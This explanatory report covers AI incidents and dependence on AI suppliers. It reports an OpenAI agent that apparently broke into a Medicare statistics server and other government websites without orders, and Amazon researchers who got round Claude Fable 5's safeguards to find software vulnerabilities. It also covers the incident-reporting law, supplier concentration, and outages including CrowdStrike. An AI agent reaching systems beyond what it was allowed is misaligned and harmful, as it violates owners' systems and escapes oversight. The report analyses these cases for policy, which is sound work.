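| Malfunction | The developer, and a safety regulator if one has authority | The developer, if a product or AI law requires it | Usually only if somebody was reckless or negligent |
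| Loss of control | The developer, outside evaluators and AI safety institutes | In Australia nobody yet, under AI law | Unclear when nobody intended the intrusion |
| National-security incident | Intelligence and cyber security agencies | Government bodies, under their own rules | Possibly, though secrecy may limit a prosecution |

The Medicare breach was first classed as a software flaw. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" by email to an inbox for tips from the public. Services Australia checked the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact and gradually escalated it. When a ministerial adviser asked on 19 September whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, its head of cyber security said it had not, because work so far had focused on verifying and fixing the problem.

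That was a reasonable way to handle a flaw in an old statistics server. But whether the same agent had entered fifty other systems mattered more to the country, and staff who ask only whether the server is safe will not check that.

The breach became a security matter after it was publicly announced. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with five other bodies, including ASD, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Services Australia therefore helped review a case that involved its own conduct. The government published the recommendations but withheld the report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Marles said the report showed the country had "really good cybersecurity protections", but outsiders cannot check that claim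 without the report.

### Whether anyone committed a crime

Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, but the police never investigated this one. In early November the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Government sources thought a breach of the law unlikely, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. HeadTopics goes further and says the agent broke no current law, which overstates the evidence because no court has considered the matter.

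Intent is difficult to establish because hacking offences are generally written for a person who knows that the access is unauthorised. An agent is not a person, and the people at OpenAI apparently did not know what it was doing. The American order of June 2026 has a similar limit, because it directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI agents to break into computers.

The Australian review suggested an offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that anyone intended the intrusion, only that the precautions were inadequate. In the Medicare case, they would probably ask why an agent without the usual safeguards could reach live government websites, and why nobody noticed for weeks.

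The proposal could also discourage companies from admitting to breaches. OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a breach that the agency had missed, and under the new offence that email might be used as evidence against the company. Parliament's AI committee offers a partial solution in its final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. It recommends that regulators should not be able to use information from compulsory incident reports to impose penalties, though they could still penalise a company based on their own investigation.

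This bargain seems sensible, because a government that cannot detect such intrusions needs the reports more than the fines. But a company could avoid having anything to report by never searching its agents' records, so the law would also have to require developers to keep and search these records.

None of this is in force. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. The review asks officials only to "consider" compulsory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets no rule or start date. The government has promised more, including independent testing of models and a regulator that can impose significant penalties, but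 it does not plan to introduce the legislation until 2027.

European law might not have required a report on infrastructure grounds either. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and neither breach is known to have caused that.

### How a government could mistake an accident for an attack

No published account suggests that a government mistook either breach for the work of a foreign state. The danger is hypothetical, but the Medicare case shows how it could arise.

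In a hypothetical case, an American company's agent is trying to answer a test question about another country's fuel reserves. During a border crisis, it breaks into that country's energy ministry, reads some settings, creates a small file and reads it back. To the ministry's security staff, this would look like an intruder checking whether it could plant something more harmful later. They would find no ransom demand or sign of stolen bank details, so they might well rule out criminals. They would learn little from the source of the traffic, because spies can rent American computers too. Probably nobody would guess that an agent was trying to answer a test question.

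Activity by these agents is already difficult to attribute. The research laboratory Transluce found what looked like a crude and unsuccessful attack by OpenAI's agents on the website of the US Department of Education. It also found unusual activity on other federal and state websites but could not attribute all of it to OpenAI, according to Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*, a Romanian news report.

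An AI agent that breaks into a statistics portal when tensions are low is unlikely to start a war. Officials may also learn to consider early on whether an agent acted without orders. But a state caught spying inside a power company's network could then blame a badly supervised agent, which would make real accidents harder to prove in a crisis.

A warning sent before the victim notices an intrusion is more believable than an explanation given after the intruder is caught. OpenAI's email was late but still had this advantage. For such warnings to work between governments, the company would first have to tell its own government, which no Australian law yet requires. The message would then have to reach someone on duty who could wake a minister. An inbox that staff check once a day would be too slow, as would a chain of briefings that takes nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

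Kwon's lesson about partial information applies even more strongly in a crisis. A first message within hours could say only that an agent had entered a named system by accident and that its operator had stopped it. A second could give the times, the network addresses, the files the agent had read or changed, and whether other copies were still running. The two governments would need to agree beforehand who may speak publicly and when. Services Australia's head of cyber security wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. Between rivals, a leak could push a leader to retaliate before the explanation arrived.

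The planned channel between the United States and China could carry such messages. The receiving government could compare technical details, such as times and files, with its own records. A match would make the account more credible, but it would not prove that nobody ordered the intrusion. A government without such records would have to rely entirely on its rival's word.

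## Dependence on a few AI suppliers

When a hospital network's AI supplier fails, operations stop because the hospitals have arranged their work around the service and have no replacement. Unlike a break-in by an AI agent acting without orders, this kind of failure involves no intruder for the victim to find.

This dependence can build up through decisions that each save money. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check the surgery schedule that two clerks draw up. A year later, the model draws up the schedule and the clerks check it. When one clerk retires, the hospital does not replace her, and the IT department then stops paying for the old scheduling program, which nobody has opened for months. After four years, the model has a good record, but the hospital can no longer schedule surgery without it.

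Reliance on an AI supplier becomes dependence when a replacement could not arrive in time, and the time available varies with the task. If the service stopped, a water plant may need another way to set the chlorine dose within hours, while its billing office could probably wait a few weeks.

A supplier can disrupt its customers even when its software works. It can raise its price in the middle of a utility's budget year, retire a model, or obey a government order to cut off some of its customers. Srinivas Mukkamala, who runs the security company Securin, mentions a model provider that sharply reduced a coding start-up's direct access with less than five days' notice. A hospital that has to test a new model before using it on patients would struggle to switch that quickly.

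### Ten utilities and one supplier

Suppose the AI at each of ten water utilities has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a day, whether each utility has its own supplier or all ten share one, but many utilities are much more likely to fail at once if they share a supplier.

If the ten utilities fail independently, the chance that exactly five fail on the same day is 252 × 0.01^5 × 0.99^5, where 252 is the number of ways to choose five utilities out of ten. Adding the much smaller chances of six or more failures gives about 0.00000002. If all ten share a supplier whose failure stops them all, the chance that five or more fail is the chance that the supplier fails, 0.01.

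| | Ten separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one utility fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more fail together | 0.00000002 | 0.01 |
| How often five or more fail together | About once in 110,000 years | Once in 100 days |

This is a common-cause failure. With a shared supplier, something goes wrong on only 1 per cent of days, compared with nearly 10 per cent with separate suppliers, but on those days everything fails.

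A manager at one of the utilities would not notice the difference, because her AI fails on three or four days a year whether or not the utilities share a supplier. She therefore has no reason of her own to pay extra for a supplier that her neighbours do not use. The difference matters for the region's emergency response. If there are enough emergency crews and water tankers to help two utilities at a time, independent failures will exceed that limit about once in 24 years, while failures of a shared supplier will exceed it every 100 days.

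Real cases fall between the two columns. Separate suppliers can still fail together, for example in the same storm, and a supplier's fault may affect only some of its customers. A large shared supplier may also be more reliable than ten small ones. If it failed on 0.1 per cent of days, each town would lose its AI a tenth as often, but the chance of five or more towns losing their AI on the same day would still be about 40,000 times higher than with separate suppliers. A town's residents might reasonably prefer the shared supplier even though the region's emergency planners might not.

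### What financial regulators know

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, examined how far banks and other financial institutions depend on suppliers of generative AI in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The report divides the supply chain into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. It finds that the market for specialised chips is the most concentrated and that a few global companies dominate cloud computing. The high cost of training also pushes the market for models towards concentration, although cheaper models with published weights may counteract this.

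Whether this concentration threatens the financial system depends on how widely institutions use generative AI, how critical the tasks are and how easily another supplier could take over. The FSB says institutions appear to be adopting the technology cautiously, with "apparently limited use" for critical functions so far.

Authorities have limited information about how much financial firms depend on particular AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collect data on AI adoption, but they define AI differently, and firms can usually choose whether to answer. Only a few authorities ask how critical an AI application is. A regulator could therefore learn that forty banks use the same model without learning whether any of them would have to stop making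 payments if the model failed.

Banks or utilities that use similar AI models can also fail together while every supplier is working normally, so uptime records would not reveal the problem. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, lists the widespread use of similar models and training data as a danger separate from reliance on a few providers. If many banks' models respond to bad news in the same way, the banks may all sell the same assets within minutes. Utilities whose models were trained on data from the same mild summers could all underestimate demand in a heatwave.

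Regulators have since made more specific requests. In draft guidance from June 2026, they asked institutions to manage concentration in the AI supply chain and plan for business continuity, according to the law firm Linklaters. In August the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. He called for financial institutions to have robust response and recovery plans and for critical third-party providers to be resilient, according to a summary of the letter in FSB (2026). The board's decisions are not binding, so national authorities would have to turn these requests into duties.

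### Energy and health care

The figures for energy and health care are weaker. Mukkamala writes that about 81 per cent of North American utilities already use AI-related technologies and that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised over 1,600 medical devices that use AI. He sells security services and was arguing for spending on resilience, but his numbers may still be right.

The larger problem is that these figures do not measure dependence. "AI-related technologies" could mean a program that balances the grid or a chatbot that answers questions about bills. An authorised device may sit unused, and a hospital that uses one may have a radiologist who can read the same scan. According to Mukkamala, the decision-support system of eSanjeevani, India's national telemedicine service, assisted 282 million consultations between April 2023 and November 2025, but AI-recommended diagnoses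 aided only 12 million of them, about 4 per cent. Even the smaller figure does not show how many doctors could not have made a diagnosis without the recommendation.

The market shares he cites have a similar weakness, because they measure the volume of spending or use rather than how critical each use is. The three largest cloud providers took roughly 67 per cent of global spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for about 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. A regulator can use such shares to decide which companies to ask about first. But a marketing agency that generates a million slogans adds more to a supplier's share than a hospital that uses a model to sort a few hundred patients a day.

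A regulator would learn more by asking which AI-dependent services are essential, how long they could run without AI, and what it would take to restore them. Mukkamala suggests that governments and operators should be able to answer these questions.

### AI that advises and AI that controls

The answers depend heavily on whether the AI gives advice or carries out decisions. If a grid operator's AI forecasts demand for a human controller and then stops working, the controller can still run the grid using last week's figures. If the AI sends commands to power stations and batteries itself, nobody is balancing the grid after it fails until a person or a simpler program takes over. A wrong command also takes effect immediately, whereas a controller has a chance to reject wrong advice.

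The difference between an AI that advises and one that controls can fade without anyone deciding it should. A controller who has accepted every forecast for three years may no longer know how to make one, and the utility may have cut the staff who could. The AI still only advises, but the utility depends on it almost as much as if the AI were in control. This dependence would not show up in a survey that covered only whether a human approves each decision.

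The financial guidance mostly addresses the risk that AI agents will take wrong actions. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final October 2026 version calls for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get a person's approval. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the guidance's warning that highly autonomous agents could cause "disruption to connected systems". Approval would help if an agent tried to send the same payment twice, but not if the agent were unavailable and the people who approved its payments had never learned to make them.

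### A faulty update in July 2024

The clearest recent example of a common-cause failure happened on 19 July 2024, though it did not involve a faulty AI model. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective configuration file for its Windows security software. Computers that received the file crashed, and many could not restart. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments and some banks could not serve customers.

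Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. It did so much damage because CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that run critical services. Critical services can therefore depend on a supplier with a small market share, which is another reason to use market shares only as a starting point for investigation.

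CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but that did not fix computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. An AI model that runs on its supplier's servers would be easier to restore, because a repair there reaches every customer at once. But if an update to the model is faulty, these customers can go back to the previous version only if the supplier still offers it.

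CrowdStrike's customers would have suffered much less if the company had sent its faulty update to a small group first and waited an hour. The same precaution would work for updates to AI models and takes little effort, but it delays urgent security fixes, leaving everyone outside the first group exposed for that hour.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, all users of the AI model Claude Fable 5 lost access to it because of a US government order. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners in cyber defence. On 12 June, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model.

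Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, although it also says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre judged its safeguards extremely strong.

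CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order covered only foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. De Mooy's statement that the government shut the models down is accurate about the result but leaves out Anthropic's decision to extend the shutdown to all users. A supplier that could check nationality might have kept serving Americans, though a hospital in Lyon or a foreign nurse in Chicago would still have lost access.

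On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, described as "certain trusted partners" in a letter from the commerce secretary quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. Users were without Fable 5 for 19 days. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) counts 18 because it stops at the announcement.

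No published account describes a critical service that stopped as a result. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short a time for a hospital to come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept running, as exchange4media's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 globally after US security order* (2026) reports. The case shows how suddenly access can end, but it gives little indication of what would happen if the same order cut off a model that hospitals had used for two years.

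Switching to another cloud provider would not have restored access, because Fable 5 also became unavailable on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When the model returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The system passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An operator that had tested Fable 5 for a critical task would have needed to test the changed system before relying on it, so its interruption could have lasted longer than 19 days.

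### The outages of November 2026

Five months later, people were quick to blame AI for a run of failures. On Thursday 12 November, a Microsoft outage disrupted email and other services. The next day, a communications failure stopped flights from taking off across the United States. On Monday, the bank JPMorgan Chase had a software problem and United Airlines had a separate failure. Apple and the NSA had trouble on Tuesday.

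On the Monday evening Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, told Fox News that he was 98 per cent certain no cyberattack was involved. He then repeated a technology expert's theory that AI programs which rewrite code were overwhelming older systems, but would not name the expert. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that he offered no technical evidence. The Hindustan Times nevertheless headlined its report *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). By the next day Mullin was blaming ageing computer systems that needed upgrades.

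Outlook India reports that the stoppage was not linked to an AI program that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to manage air traffic. Townhall's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, found the theory "especially convincing" because the FAA had greatly expanded that program on 10 November, three days before the flights stopped.

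The FAA's preliminary finding is much more mundane. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and gave up. He returned on 13 November, not knowing that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault, and eventually forced the installation through. This flooded a backup copper line with signals, which spread through the network.

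Communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the instability started at about 3.30 p.m. and traffic returned at 8.15 p.m. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights, according to a Reuters figure that Outlook India cites.

The companies involved still disagree about the fault. Each gives an explanation that suits its own interests, and none of the explanations involves AI. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the maker of the new device says the device worked as L3Harris had configured it. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* describes a report in which Cisco, the maker of the older routers, criticises L3Harris for detecting the instability late.

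The copper line is the most useful detail for the ten utilities, because the FAA had a backup and the failure spread through it. The FAA also relied on a single contractor for the network, so the Arkansas failure had the same structure as a fault at a shared AI supplier.

#### A more indirect part for AI

AI may still have contributed to some of the other outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's trouble came from installing patches for the PHP vulnerability that researchers had found with AI the month before (*Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'*, 2026). He expected that system upgrades had also caused the wider run of failures. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) relays a claim from two unnamed people that most of the outages appeared to be linked to efforts to repair flaws rapidly with AI.

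Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official quoted in FOX 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages*, said the outages probably happen because companies use AI to find bugs, rush to install the repairs, and break something in the process. If he is right, AI can cause a common-cause failure without running in any of the systems that fail, because many organisations install the same repair in the same week. The hypothesis is reasonable but has little public evidence behind it, and it does not fit what the FAA found about the stoppage of flights, the best-documented case.

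The week may not have been very unusual. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026), Rob Karas of CISA said his team compared it with the previous 52 and found outages up only "a little bit". Two of the failures were so large that people started noticing the small ones too.

To blame an AI system for a failure, an investigator needs to show at least that the system was connected to what failed and that it did something at the right time that could have caused the failure. The FAA took nearly three weeks to reach a preliminary answer about a router, while the defence minister in the border crisis described earlier would have had one night.

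| Question | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Fable 5, June 2026 | Stoppage of flights, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the event harm? | Air travel, hospitals, banks and others | Access to an AI model; no critical service is known to have stopped | Air travel |
| What part does AI play? | None in the fault | A service withdrawn from its users | None, on the evidence so far |
| Who intended the harm? | Nobody | The government meant to exclude foreign nationals, but did not order a general shutdown | Nobody |
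| How far does the harm spread? | To 8.5 million computers | To every user of the model | To 17 of 22 control centres and flights nationwide |

### What a second supplier would change

Adding a second supplier is the obvious way to reduce dependence on one, but the benefit depends on how the operators use it. If five of the ten utilities move to a new supplier, the chance that five or more fail together almost doubles, from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent, because a failure at either supplier can now bring down five. The chance that all ten fail drops from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. This helps a region that could cope with five failures but not ten, and does little for one that could cope with only two.

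Utilities are better off if each can switch between both suppliers. If the suppliers fail independently, both are down on only 0.01 per cent of days, or about once in 27 years. But rival suppliers may rent the same cloud or buy the same chips. If a shared cloud accounts for 0.4 percentage points of each supplier's 1 per cent, both are down on at least 0.4 per cent of days, and each utility loses its AI about one and a half days a year. That is about forty times as often as if the suppliers failed independently, but less than half as often as with one supplier.

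A second supplier is therefore still worth having even if it may share infrastructure with the first, though customers have good reason to ask where its model runs. Sharing a cloud is a stronger objection than sharing a source of chips, because a cloud outage can stop both models within minutes. If the supply of new chips halted, those already in data centres would keep working, but damaged equipment would be hard to replace and suppliers would have no spare capacity.

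Unless utilities have paid to reserve capacity with a backup AI supplier, it may be too overloaded to serve them when their main supplier fails, because all of that supplier's customers would switch on the same day. Keeping a backup also means testing two models, writing instructions that work for both and training staff on both. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) warns that using too many providers can make an institution's systems so complex that they are hard to manage.

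A model from another developer would have helped most users affected by an order like the one in June 2026. However, Axios reports that OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers around that time, so a hospital might not have been able to buy an equally capable replacement. An older, weaker model would have been easier to get, and it may be good enough for sorting patients or drafting notes if the hospital has tested it beforehand.

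### Keeping people in practice

Manual fallback protects against more kinds of disruption than a second supplier does, because paper works whether the problem is a fault, a price rise, an export order or an attack. According to Mukkamala, the Indian hospital AIIMS Delhi ran on paper for about two weeks after a ransomware attack in 2022. So a large hospital can do it, though AIIMS presumably worked more slowly, made more mistakes and relied on staff who still remembered how to work on paper.

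Keeping that ability costs money every year. Suppose a utility loses 50,000 dollars on each day its AI fails, and regular manual shifts would cost 100,000 dollars a year and prevent 80 per cent of the loss. If the AI fails on 3.65 days a year, the shifts save 146,000 dollars, which is more than they cost. If the supplier improves and the AI fails on only one day a year, the saving falls to 40,000 dollars and a careful manager would cancel the shifts. A more reliable supplier thus gives its customers a reason to let their ability to work without it decline.

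When all ten utilities fail together, each town loses more because no tankers are free. The manager's calculation leaves out this extra loss, which doesn't appear in a utility's accounts from ordinary failures. That omission is the best argument for a regulator to require the practice or pay for part of it.

A fallback doesn't have to do everything the AI does. The World Internet Conference classes such failures as Critical System Risks. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that operators keep the ability to hand control to people, run with reduced functions or return to an earlier version. A hospital could sort emergency patients by hand and postpone routine operations. A water plant could use a fixed chlorine dose that is safe for most river conditions, though this would waste some chlorine. Such plans cost much less than keeping a full second staff,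 but someone has to choose in advance what to give up.

### Domestic models and local copies

Countries worried about foreign orders may prefer a domestic model. A French hospital that used a French supplier with servers in France would have been less exposed to an order such as the one of 12 June. It could still be exposed indirectly, for example if the supplier had built its product on an American model. Switching to a domestic model also doesn't remove the risk of depending on a single supplier. If all ten utilities adopt it, the chance that they fail together remains 1 per cent, and could rise if the national supplier is less reliable than the foreign one it replaced.

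Open-weight models reduce this dependence further, because an operator can download one and run it on its own computers. Neither the developer nor a government can then withdraw the copy remotely, and a cloud outage does not affect it. The FSB notes that small language models suit this best, since they need much less computing power. A model that only sorts patients or summarises notes may not need to be large.

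An operator that runs a model itself has to buy the hardware, protect the model from intruders, install fixes and find staff who can do all this, including at night. The FSB found that proprietary models generally performed better and were more widely used, so the operator may also give up some quality. A big hospital network could probably manage. A rural water utility that already waits weeks for a contractor would depend on one overworked technician instead of an AI company.

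Local copies of a model make failures more independent only in some respects. If ten water utilities run the same open-weight model in separate buildings, a fire or unpaid bill at one will not stop the other nine. But all ten copies would still misread the same unusual river water, and an attacker who found a way to deceive one copy could use it on the others.
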